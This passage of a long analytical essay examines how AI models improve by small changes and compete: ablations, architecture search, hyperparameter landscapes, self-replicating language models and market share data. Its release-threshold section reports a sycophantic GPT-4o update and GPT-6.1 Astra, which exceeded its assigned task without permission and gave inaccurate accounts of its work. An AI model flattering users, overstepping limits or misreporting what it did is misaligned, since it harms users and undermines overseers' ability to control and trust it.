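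The data also have problems. Researchers tend to keep and publish components that help, which would exaggerate the harm done by removing them. The way Spiro gathered the experiments may have introduced an error in the opposite direction. Spiro collected 140 by hand, none of which improved the model, and used a language model to extract the other 795, of which 15.3 per cent did. Spiro attributes the difference to the hand-collected set containing only removals. But the 568 major ablations are also all removals, and 13 per cent of them, about 74, were beneficial. If the 140 are among them, all 74 must come from the remaining 428, a rate of 17 per cent. In that case, removals improved the model 0 or 17 per cent of the time, depending on how Spiro collected them.

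Some of this gap may be error, and some may be real, since the hand-collected experiments came from landmark papers whose components had proved useful. Spiro's formula gives a positive number when a score rises, so if the score is an error rate and nobody reverses the sign, a harmful removal counts as an improvement. A second reader could check the 74 against the original papers. Until someone does, the finding that removals do more harm than minor changes seems more reliable than the 13 per cent figure, which comes from one researcher's unreplicated work.

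### Hill-climbing among architectures

Ablations start from designs that somebody chose to publish. Architecture-search benchmarks avoid this bias because their makers train every design in a restricted set, good or bad. In NAS-Bench-201, for example, a network has six connections, each performing one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. Each design has 24 neighbours that differ from it in one operation.

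White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, ran a hill-climbing program from every one of these designs. At each step the program moved to the best neighbour, and it stopped when no neighbour was better. The benchmark's makers had trained each design three times with different seeds to recognise small pictures, so the researchers could use either one result per design or the average of three. For comparison, they also replaced the results with random numbers:

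| Fitness of each design | Local peaks | Starts that reached the best design | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% | 5.4 |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7% | 5.0 |
| Random number | 616 | 0.7% | 2.6 |

The version with random numbers is a House of Cards landscape. Each design has 24 neighbours and so a one in 25 chance of being a peak, which gives an expected 625 peaks, close to the 616 found. The real landscape has about a thirtieth as many. Averaging three training runs per design removed more than half of its peaks and made the best design seven times easier to reach, so much of the apparent ruggedness comes from luck in individual runs. Some luck remains in the averages, so the underlying landscape may be even smoother, but a developer who trains each design only once has to search the rougher version.

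Simple hill-climbing also performs well against more sophisticated methods. On a benchmark with about 10¹⁸ designs, White and colleagues found that it beat evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation (which builds a statistical model of the results so far) once they had removed the noise. However, the benchmark's scores are predictions fitted to a sample of trained networks, and may be smoother than real results. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), an independent study, similarly found that local search clearly beat random search and did nearly as well as the best evolutionary algorithms.

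The largest survey of such landscapes, *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (Huang and Li, 2023), mapped more than 1,500 of them. It measured autocorrelation, the correlation between the fitness of successive designs on a walk from neighbour to neighbour. Autocorrelation was high for both architectures and hyperparameters, but the architecture landscapes had considerably more local peaks. High correlation between neighbours can coexist with many peaks, as it does in the NK landscape built from blocks. Researchers also differ over how much correlation counts as smooth. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020) sets the threshold at only 0.15. An NK landscape with N = 10 and K = 7 would pass, because its correlation on a random walk is 0.2.

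These landscapes are smooth partly because people designed them to be. NAS-Bench-201 fixes the overall plan of the network and offers five operations that fit anywhere in it, so no edit produces code that crashes. A search inside the benchmark can't add a sixth operation or depart from the plan. The success of such searches is good evidence that small steps can refine a family of designs, but it doesn't show whether small steps can lead from one family to another, where Boudry and Friederich's designed leaps would matter most.

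Engineered systems don't have smooth fitness landscapes in general. According to *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024), the software settings it examined form highly rugged landscapes, with about as many local peaks as an NK landscape with N = 20 and the maximum K of 19. About 4.4 per cent of the genomes in that NK landscape are peaks, compared with 0.13 per cent of the architectures in NAS-Bench-201 after averaging.

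### Tuning the training recipe

Hyperparameters appear easier to search than architectures. Huang and Li found that most of their hyperparameter landscapes were fairly smooth and had either a single peak or a few extra peaks so shallow that a search could easily escape them. Many changes made almost no difference, especially near the best settings. Tests with a tenth of the training data usually ranked the settings in nearly the same order as full training (a median correlation above 0.85 in most cases), so a developer could reject many poor variants without fully training them. The study included image networks and several older kinds of model, but no transformers.

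Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained a transformer, a Llama model with 33 million weights, using 1,024 random combinations of settings. They did the same for a fine-tuned language model and an image network. Among the better combinations, the scores fitted a bowl-shaped loss centred on the best combination, with a little random noise. This region covered 44 per cent of the combinations for the Llama model, and 57 and 34 per cent for the other two. In such a bowl, halving the distance to the best combination cuts the excess loss to a quarter, so small steps in the right direction keep helping until the gains are too small to distinguish from the noise.

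The noise was small. When the researchers retrained the image network 128 times with the same settings, its error rate typically varied by only about 0.12 percentage points, and only poor settings gave noticeably more variable results. But they inferred the bowl from the spread of the scores without checking that good settings were neighbours, and two separate bowls of equal depth would give nearly the same spread. Huang and Li's direct comparison of neighbours makes a single bowl more plausible, though not for transformers.

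The bowl also gives a measure of how hard a model is to tune. If γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter, the share of combinations whose loss is within Δ of the best possible is proportional to

Δ^(γ/2)

When γ = 4, halving the allowed gap cuts the share of acceptable combinations to a quarter of its previous value, compared with about 71 per cent when γ = 1.

In a follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that γ falls towards one as language models grow. The share of random combinations close to the best loss (within 0.1 bits per character of text) rose from 7.9 per cent with 4 million weights to 28.1 per cent with 134 million. A developer would need 37 random tries with the smaller model and 10 with the larger to have a 95 per cent chance of finding such a combination. This is encouraging for gradual change in large models, where each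 failed run costs the most. But the largest model in the study had only 268 million weights, so applying the trend to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

The same study suggests that a change's value can depend on model size. The researchers tested where to put normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal signals at a steady size. Placing them before the main operations of each block worked better as models grew. A developer who tests designs only on small models might therefore keep the wrong one.

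### The boundary of trainability

The landscape is much less orderly at the edge of the region where training works. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a tiny network with 16 hidden units, varying two hyperparameters at a time, usually the learning rates of its two layers. Training succeeded for some combinations, and the loss grew without limit for others. The boundary between them was fractal, with new detail at every magnification over more than ten orders of magnitude. In places, an extremely small change in a learning rate could determine whether the network trained successfully.

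A fractal boundary limits how much precision helps. Suppose a researcher divides a map of the two learning rates into small squares of side ε. If the boundary has dimension D, the number of squares it passes through is proportional to ε^(−D), so their total area is proportional to

ε^(2−D)

An ordinary smooth line has D = 1, and making the sides of the squares a tenth as long cuts the uncertain area to a tenth. With D = 1.98, the same change cuts it by less than 5 per cent.

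In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) repeated the experiment with a small transformer of about 96,000 weights that learned to predict characters in Shakespeare. The boundary's dimension ranged from 1.54 to 1.98 in different places. This is weaker evidence of a true fractal for two reasons. Torkamandi counted a run as successful if it met several fixed criteria, including a cut-off for the final loss, so two runs on opposite sides of the boundary might have nearly the same loss. A random scatter of successes and failures would also give a dimension close to 2.

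Such boundaries may still be common. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that adding simple ripples to a smooth loss produces one if the ripples are large enough to create separate dips.

The boundary's effect on gradual adaptation depends mainly on how close to it developers work. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings often lie near the edge of instability, so a lineage that kept improving its learning rate might get steadily better until training suddenly failed. But the finest detail in Torkamandi's maps concerns differences of a hundred-thousandth or less, and developers usually change a learning rate by far more than that. In practice, the boundary probably acts as a sudden failure point whose exact position is uncertain. Developers can stay safely away from it by accepting slightly slower training, and a run that crosses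 it usually fails too obviously for anyone to build on it.

### Code that copies itself with errors

Architecture benchmarks and hyperparameter searches vary only the parts of a model that people have made safe to vary. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied what happens without that protection. In these experiments, a small language model writes out the program that builds and trains its offspring. It sometimes writes a wrong character, and these errors are the mutations. (Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran the experiments under Hintze's direction.)

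The first ancestor's program was almost entirely working code. Hintze took 20 offspring in each of three generations, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 were all dead ends. One, for instance, saved its finished model under the wrong file name. The sample is small, and even if one error in six were harmless, all 17 would be fatal about 5 per cent of the time. Even so, these errors were much more dangerous than the minor changes in Spiro's collection, only half of which did any harm. Code still makes sense after an engineer changes a setting, but usually not after a random character error.

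Hintze then added text that the program copied but never used. One model miscopied a word in it, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring. Heredity and variation were therefore present, but no improvement had yet appeared that selection could favor.

The models began to improve after Hintze changed how the program stored its settings. In the new version, many separate lines each nudged a setting such as the learning rate up or down, and the program skipped any damaged line. An error in one of these lines could then shift a setting slightly without breaking anything. As with the dial positions stored in binary, the storage format determined which variants were neighbours. Hintze started with a model that copied itself poorly, with only 5.5 per cent of its offspring being exact copies, and let 100 models compete for a limited amount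 of computing. Early on, only 7 to 12 of the 100 could reproduce. After 16 generations, copying accuracy had reached 92 per cent, and every surviving model carried the same two mutations, which had widened the network and raised its learning rate.

Another lineage learned a simple task, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Its program contained a table of 64 letters that controlled its moves, and Hintze arranged for most errors to fall in that table. Its score rose from 47.5 to 100 per cent in 107 steps, about as fast as when an ordinary program made the mutations. Hintze selected a different lineage, which carried 100 facts, only for fast and accurate copying. It produced no beneficial mutation in 300 steps, and errors built up in 26 of the facts because the facts did not affect selection.

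In the last of these evolutionary experiments, the models passed on their weights directly. Each model's weights produced a program, which copied the weights with small random changes. The program also contained a table for the block-catching task, on which the ancestor scored 50 per cent. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The working models improved on average to only 57 to 60 per cent, then stalled.

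Meanwhile, the share of working models fell. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out in a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them, even though this rate changed only about one of the 10,761 weights per copy. The copying code took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 characters, so a mutation that altered the program was more likely to damage the copying than to improve the table. In Lewontin's terms, quasi-independence failed, because the models could seldom vary their skill at the task without risking their ability to reproduce.

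Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because, in each, a mutation switched off the step that altered the weights, so every later copy was exact. Such a model has an immediate advantage because none of its offspring carry fatal mutations, but its lineage can no longer adapt. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 further populations died out.

These failures suggest that gradual improvement would be harder for a population of models that had to copy themselves than for one that people copy. They don't show that weights are unsuited to evolution in general. In other experiments, noise in the weights of large pretrained models led to steady improvement, but a separate program did the copying and mutations couldn't damage it. Hintze's models were also tiny, and a larger network might have enough spare capacity to protect its copying code.

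## How small capability differences affect competitive success

A slightly better AI model usually gains some customers but not the whole market. In usage data, customers move quickly from one version of a model to the next, while customers of rival models mostly don't switch. Developers' release decisions create sharper differences in success, since a developer may release one model to everyone and withhold a similar one.

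Competitive success for an AI model includes being used by customers and being used as the starting point for later models. An organism must survive before it can reproduce, but a model can have either kind of success without the other. For example, a model with millions of customers may never be used to build another model.

### A formula for customers' choices

Economists often describe how customers divide among rival products with the logit formula. If model i has quality qᵢ, its share of the market is

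share of i = exp(bqᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(bqⱼ)

The sum covers every model on offer, including i, and b measures how strongly customers respond to quality. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes this form for the market in large AI models. The table gives the share of a model that is better than its rivals by 0.1:

| b | Against one rival | Against nine equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
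| 1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 94.3% |

The gain in quality barely changes the model's success when b is 1, but brings it nearly the whole market when b is 50. The size of b depends on the units of quality, so the relevant figure is b multiplied by the typical quality gap between one model and the next.

A better model always gets a larger share than a worse one, so a high b doesn't create local peaks. But it makes a variant less likely to survive a temporary setback. With b at 50, a variant that is 0.1 worse than its only rival gets 0.7 per cent of the market and may disappear, even if a further change would have made it the best.

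The formula can describe customers who each score every model by its quality plus their personal taste for it, then choose the one with the highest score. A small gain in quality changes few customers' choices if their tastes vary widely, which makes b low, but it changes almost all of their choices if their tastes are nearly the same.

Some public leaderboards rank chatbots in a similar way, by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of these comparisons equal to

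1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4 per cent of direct comparisons. People can hardly tell the two models apart, yet the lead can decide which one is in first place. If customers simply pick the top model, it gets all of them despite the near tie. A 51.4 per cent share is two standard errors above 50 only after about 4,800 comparisons, so with fewer votes the order may be largely luck.

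### Switching after a release

The best evidence on actual customers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. Switching models there takes little effort, so customers should respond to quality more strongly than elsewhere. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). They measured usage in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

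The set of leading models changed quickly. The ten most used models of December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens that month. They had about 30 per cent in September and none in February, before their release.

Much of the visible switching was from a model to its successor. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new version rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced Claude 3.7 in the same way, although many customers kept the older version. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, had grown rapidly without visibly taking usage from other models.

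The simple logit formula can't produce the Claude pattern. Under it, the ratio between two models' shares depends only on their own qualities, so a newcomer takes the same proportion of customers from every rival. Customers instead behaved as if b were high between versions of Claude and low between Claude and its competitors. An improved model can therefore take most of its parent's customers but very few from unrelated models.

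These releases are an imperfect test of small differences. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows a large gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 142, and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. Demirer and colleagues also had no control group, so they had to compare usage before and after each release. The data would look the same whether a popular application changed its default model that week or thousands of customers switched on their own.

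### Price and persistence

Prices provide a cleaner test because several companies often run the same openly published model at different prices, so model quality is constant. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 1 per cent lower price brought a provider about 1.1 per cent more usage. If one of two otherwise equal providers charged 10 per cent less, it would get about 53 per cent of their combined usage. That is close to the result for b = 1, even though the customers are choosing between copies of the same model. Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses providers for customers partly by price.

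Much of the market also does not respond to large price differences between models. Models with published weights cost nearly 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores, but they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found almost no relationship between a model's price and its total usage. That comparison probably understates how much customers care about price, since better models tend to cost more.

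Customers often keep using a model after a rival has overtaken it on tests. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude scored 60.4 per cent on a programming benchmark and cost $3 per million tokens, while Gemini scored 72.9 per cent and cost $1.25. Customers still used Claude more in the weeks after Gemini's release, partly because Google initially limited how much developers could use Gemini. Fradkin suggests that Claude may also have had strengths that the benchmark did not measure, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular programming tools.

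Older models can stay in use after their developer has replaced them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports continued demand for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after later Qwen releases. This is plausibly because companies have already tested their software with the old version, adjusted their instructions to suit it, and brought the costs under control. A slightly better model may not be worth repeating that work.

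Aubakirova and colleagues found that most groups of new users left a model quickly, but a few early groups stayed. About 40 per cent of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. They attribute this to the models being the first to do a job those users needed, after which the users built their systems around them. If they are right, one of two equally good models can succeed more than the other because it arrived earlier. That would lower what Godfrey-Smith calls S, the extent to which success depends on a model's intrinsic character.

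### Turnover at the top

The lead on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and Epoch AI puts the median time in the lead at about seven weeks. If every customer wanted the most capable model, usage would have shifted every few weeks too. Some of the leads were too small to be reliable. In the last change counted, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty interval for each model was more than 11 points wide.

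The leader in usage also changed often, but these changes didn't follow the index. Demirer and colleagues found that the most used model on OpenRouter typically stayed first for a few months. OpenAI's models led the index for more than 200 days of 2025, but the companies with the largest share of OpenRouter usage that year were, at different times, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenRouter shows only part of OpenAI's success, because customers can also buy from OpenAI directly or through Azure.

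A model with a narrow capability lead can still attract little usage. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 on the index by half a point in October 2025, but in Aubakirova and colleagues' data, which run to the end of November, its total usage on OpenRouter was about 1/2,600 of Claude Sonnet 4's. By then it had been available for less than two months, and its price per token was 18 times as high.

Most customers used models less capable than the best ones. Demirer and colleagues rated models using an index of test results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but models scoring 0.6 or less processed about nine tenths of the tokens.

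### Many niches

One reason is that customers need models for different tasks. Programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for people who wanted translations. The leading model also varied by task, and customers adopted new versions faster for programming and legal work than for trivia and marketing.

Usage was much more concentrated within single tasks than across the whole marketplace. In translation, it was about as concentrated as if two models had split the usage 89 per cent to 11. A high b within each niche would produce this pattern, but so could one large translation service that mostly used one model.

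Even when competition within each niche is steep, a model's total market share can respond gradually to small improvements. Suppose two models compete in ten niches of equal size, with b at 50 in each. Model A is 0.45 behind in the first niche, 0.35 behind in the second, and so on up to 0.45 ahead in the tenth, so each model has half of the total market. If A then improves by 0.1 in every niche, it overtakes its rival in only one, and its total share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. In a single market where the two models started level, the same improvement would raise A's share from 50 to 99.3 per cent.

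Differences in customers' minimum standards also make sales rise gradually with capability. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each customer has a reservation quality and pays for a model only if it is at least that good. If 1,000 customers' reservation qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quality gain of 0.01 wins ten of them. If all 1,000 have the same reservation quality, the gain wins either everyone or no one.

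The Azure records suggest that individual firms make nearly all-or-nothing choices. In a typical month up to June 2025, more than half used only one model, and most of the others gave over 90 per cent of their usage to a single model. Total demand therefore seems to be smooth more because customers differ from one another than because each customer divides its use in proportion to quality. Demand could become less smooth if a few very large buyers, or software that picks models for many customers at once, made most of the decisions.

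### Release thresholds

A developer's decision to withhold a model applies to every customer, so variety among customers can't smooth out its effect. Suppose a company requires a safety score of 90 to release a model. A model that scores 90.1 may reach hundreds of millions of people, while a nearly identical one that scores 89.9 reaches nobody. Capability and safety may both have changed smoothly during training, but customer use jumps at the threshold.

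OpenAI has twice withdrawn a model in a way that shows the effect. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which flattered people, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update went from wide use to none within days.

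OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Interactions of this kind make an NK landscape rugged, so part of the jump was in the model's behaviour and not just in OpenAI's decision.

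In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Afterwards, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and decided that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release even when trial users were pleased. The withdrawn version would probably have failed this new standard.

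In the later case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, before any customer had used it. The company had released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, as Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It sometimes exceeded its assigned task without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

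The case of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't good evidence about small differences in capability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which taken literally means that a narrow miss left it with no customers. But Gangwar describes the model as an expected major improvement, especially at working without human help, despite the small change in version number.

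GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, as it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. If persistence makes a model more useful but less safe, a lineage can improve by becoming more persistent only until it reaches the safety threshold. After that, it needs changes that improve usefulness without reducing safety, which is Lewontin's condition of quasi-independence.

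Developers can make the jump less abrupt by releasing models in stages. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. If a model fails at that stage, it loses only a small group of users, and OpenAI learns about the fault before hundreds of millions of people encounter it.

### Success as a parent

Developers' choice of which models to build on can be as abrupt as their release decisions. Other companies can fine-tune a model only if they can obtain its weights, so a closed model may have no descendants outside the company that made it, however capable it is. A few published models have most of the descendants, as the wide family trees on Hugging Face show.

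Inside a company, a developer might train several candidates and continue only from the one with the highest test score, so the winner gets all the descendants even if its lead is tiny. Errors in the test make this rule less severe. Suppose one of two candidates is truly half a point better, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The better candidate will win about 64 per cent of the time. With a true lead of two points, it will win about 92 per cent of the time. Its chance of becoming the parent therefore rises smoothly with its true lead, even though only one candidate is chosen each time.

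A model that fails a release threshold can still be the parent of later models. OpenAI could train GPT-6.1 Astra further until it meets the standard, or use it to help build another model. The lineage would then survive but return to the market later, as long as OpenAI kept paying for versions that earned no revenue.

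## Whether a rugged landscape favours design over selection

A rugged landscape hinders selection that works by small, blind steps, but it also makes the effects of a redesign hard to predict. Designers gain from ruggedness only if they know something about distant designs that they could not have learned from nearby ones. A smooth landscape does not favour selection either, because methods that can measure its slope climb it far faster than selection does.

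The argument that ruggedness favours design has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On a rugged landscape, selection acting on small blind changes gets stuck on local peaks.
2. The fitness landscape of AI models is rugged.
3. Designers can foresee what lies beyond a valley and go straight there.
4. Design will therefore improve AI models further than selection can.

Boudry and Friederich defend something close to the premise about foresight, but they do not defend the premise about ruggedness. The evidence on ruggedness is mixed. Most small random changes to a large model's weights do little harm, and hill-climbing works well among ready-made architectures, but a random character error in model-building code usually breaks the code. The argument therefore applies to some kinds of change at most.

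### How far small blind steps can go

Kauffman and Levin found that, for a wide class of systems, the peaks that selection can reach in small steps get closer to average fitness as complexity grows. On the most rugged NK landscapes, the average genome has a fitness of 0.5 if the genes' contributions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a genome's fitness is their average. A typical local peak then has a fitness of about 0.64 with 10 genes but only 0.53 with 1,000, because averages of many random numbers lie close to 0.5. The best genome has a fitness of about 0.8 in both cases, so a designer who could find it would do far better than selection.

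### Blind long jumps

A population might escape a local peak by changing many things at once. Kauffman and Levin call this a long jump and compare it to travel in the Alps. A walker who moves one metre stays at nearly the same altitude, but the altitude 50 kilometres away is unrelated to the starting altitude. A long enough jump therefore amounts to picking a new fitness value at random, even on a landscape that is smooth over short distances.

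Random draws produce fewer and fewer improvements. The first draw is the best so far by default. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of being the best of three, and so on. The expected number of record-setting draws in n trials is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is about 7.5 for 1,000 trials and 14.4 for a million. The first thousand trials produce about as many records as the next 999,000. If each trial were a full training run of a large model, a developer could never afford the later ones.

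Kauffman and Levin's estimate is slightly higher. They assume that each improvement lands halfway between the current rank and the top, so the wait for the next one doubles every time. This gives about 10 improvements in 1,000 trials and 20 in a million. They tested the estimate on the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Each doubling of the number of trials produced roughly 0.8 further improvements, compared with the 1 they predicted and the 0.69 that the sum above implies.

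In other simulations on correlated landscapes, a search that made one change at a time improved quickly and then stalled after about 60 steps. Searches that made two or three changes at a time kept finding improvements, while four at a time worked more slowly and long jumps more slowly still. Kauffman and Levin argue that long jumps are slow because they make no use of the good hill the search has already found. Blind selection therefore has a way to leave a local peak, provided that the landscape is not completely random.

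### How good foresight has to be

Foresight would make long jumps worthwhile if it told designers where to land. Suppose that a developer can think of 1,000 designs but can afford to train only one, and that the designs' true fitness follows a bell curve. The developer trains the design with the best forecast. The result depends on how closely forecasts correlate with true fitness:

| Correlation of forecast and fitness | Expected fitness of the chosen design | Blind trials needed to do as well |
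|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 standard deviations above average | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 above average | 12 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 above average | About 340 |

Accurate foresight saves hundreds of training runs, and vague foresight saves almost none.

Ruggedness makes accurate forecasting harder. On the smoothest NK landscape with ten genes, testing one genome and its ten neighbours shows which digit is better for each gene, so a researcher can identify the best of all 1,024 genomes after 11 tests. On the most rugged one, testing 1,023 genomes reveals nothing about the fitness of the last. The continuity that lets selection climb also lets designers learn from experience. If the landscape of AI models were as rugged as advocates of design suppose, past models would be a poor guide to new ones.

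### Simulated firms and real patents

Management researchers have studied the same difficulty in companies, which also have to combine many interacting choices. Daniel Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) simulated organisations in which the value of each attribute depended on the others. An organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect because it influenced which peak the organisation found. Tightly coupled organisations, whose attributes interacted strongly, failed more often when the environment changed. Managers can think ahead, but Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) note that people with limited knowledge see only a few opportunities, mainly those close at hand. A designer can therefore still end up on the nearest local peak.

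Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, gave simulated decision-makers some foresight in the form of a simple map that covered only a few dimensions of a much more complicated landscape. Even these crude maps were a powerful guide early in the search. This supports a modest version of the case for design, in which people use a rough theory to choose a promising region and then improve by trial and error.

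Such a map also needs some continuity in the landscape. Suppose it covers three of ten genes and shows the average fitness for each of their eight possible settings. On a smooth NK landscape where every gene matters equally, a random genome with the best setting is about 0.95 standard deviations fitter than average. On the most rugged landscape, the advantage is only about 0.13 standard deviations, because each setting's average is taken over 128 unrelated values and these averages hardly differ.

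The best evidence for the argument comes from patents. In *Science as a Map in Technological Search* (2004), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson asked when scientific knowledge helps inventors. They took a patent's references to scientific literature as a sign that its inventors had drawn on science, and measured the patent's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. Science helped most when inventors combined tightly coupled components. Theory can direct inventors towards useful combinations, steer them away from fruitless ones and give them a reason to persist after early failures. The findings are correlations, and inventors who cited science may also have had more skill or money. Still, they fit the idea that ruggedness makes foresight more valuable to people who already have it.

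The patent result applies to AI only if developers have comparable theory. A chemist can sometimes calculate how two substances will react before anyone has mixed them. AI developers usually have to train a model to find out how its parts interact, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. They know enough to avoid many bad designs, but they probably could not reliably predict a good design unlike any they have tried.

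### A rugged landscape that bacteria can climb

Selection may also work better on rugged landscapes than the NK model implies. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine letters of a gene in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The gene encodes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, so some changes to it make the bacteria resistant. The researchers measured the fitness of 99.7 per cent of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants in the presence of the drug.

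About 93 per cent of the variants produced an enzyme that did not work. The researchers analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 variants, made up of the working ones and broken ones next to them. It had 514 peaks, about as many as they would expect on a completely random landscape. Of these, 408 were less fit than the natural gene, so a population that ended on a peak picked at random would do worse than that gene about four times in five.

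Simulated populations did much better than that. Papkou and colleagues started a million of them at random variants and let them move to fitter neighbours, and 76.5 per cent reached one of the 74 high peaks. The high peaks were much easier to reach than the low ones. The median low peak had an uphill path from only 28 variants, while the median high peak had one from 69 per cent of the landscape.

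Longer routes were less likely to go uphill all the way, but there were many more of them. If a variant differs from a peak in n letters, a population can make the n changes in n! different orders. Two steps from a high peak, 86 per cent of these shortest routes went uphill all the way. Five steps away the figure was 21 per cent, and nine steps away it was 1 per cent. But nine changes can be made in 362,880 orders, so 1 per cent is still about 3,600 uphill routes, and a population needs only one of them to reach the peak.

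The number of peaks is therefore a poor guide to how far selection can go. In NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of AI architectures, simple hill-climbing also often reached the best design despite the other peaks. Ben Kerr, a biologist at the University of Washington, said in Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023) that people have to retrain their intuitions about such landscapes, preferably on real data.

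The *E. coli* result covers only three amino acids of one enzyme at one dose of one antibiotic. It may also depend partly on a feature of biology that AI lacks. All the high peaks had one of two chemically similar amino acids at a critical position. In the genetic code, these two have similar DNA sequences, so nearly every high peak was accessible from the same large region. Papkou and colleagues think such shared regions should be common in biology, because the genetic code has evolved to make mutations less disruptive. Programming languages have not evolved this way, which may be one reason random errors in programs do so much more harm.

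### How learning smooths the landscape

Learning during an organism's lifetime can remove some of the valleys that selection would otherwise have to cross. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. II. Developmental variability and evolutionary rate*, explains how. One genotype can give rise to different individuals, through learning or through accidents of development. Selection responds to their average fitness:

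F(x̄) = Σ p(x | x̄) f(x)

Here x̄ is the average form that a genotype produces, p is the probability of each form x, and f is the fitness of that form. Suppose that eight genotypes stand in a row, and that each produces its own form half the time and each neighbouring form a quarter of the time. If forms 1 and 8 have a fitness of zero, the results for the others might be:

| Genotype | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
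|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness if it always produces its own form | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Average fitness with variable offspring | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 4 |

A population at genotype 2 would be stuck on a local peak without the variability, which makes fitness rise at every step to genotype 6. But the variability also lowers the highest peak from 8 to 6, because even the best genotype now often produces a worse form.

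Learning can provide a slope where none existed. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, whom Frank quotes, concluded that learning "provides good evolutionary paths towards sets of co-adapted alleles", meaning gene variants that work well only together. For example, suppose that an organism must have 20 switches in the right positions, and that 19 are no better than none. Selection alone has no gradual path to follow, because only one of about a million genotypes is better than the rest. But if genes set ten switches correctly and the organism can try 1,000 random settings of the other ten, it will find the right one about 62 per cent of the time. If genes set 11 correctly, it will succeed about 86 per cent of the time, so selection favours each additional correct gene.

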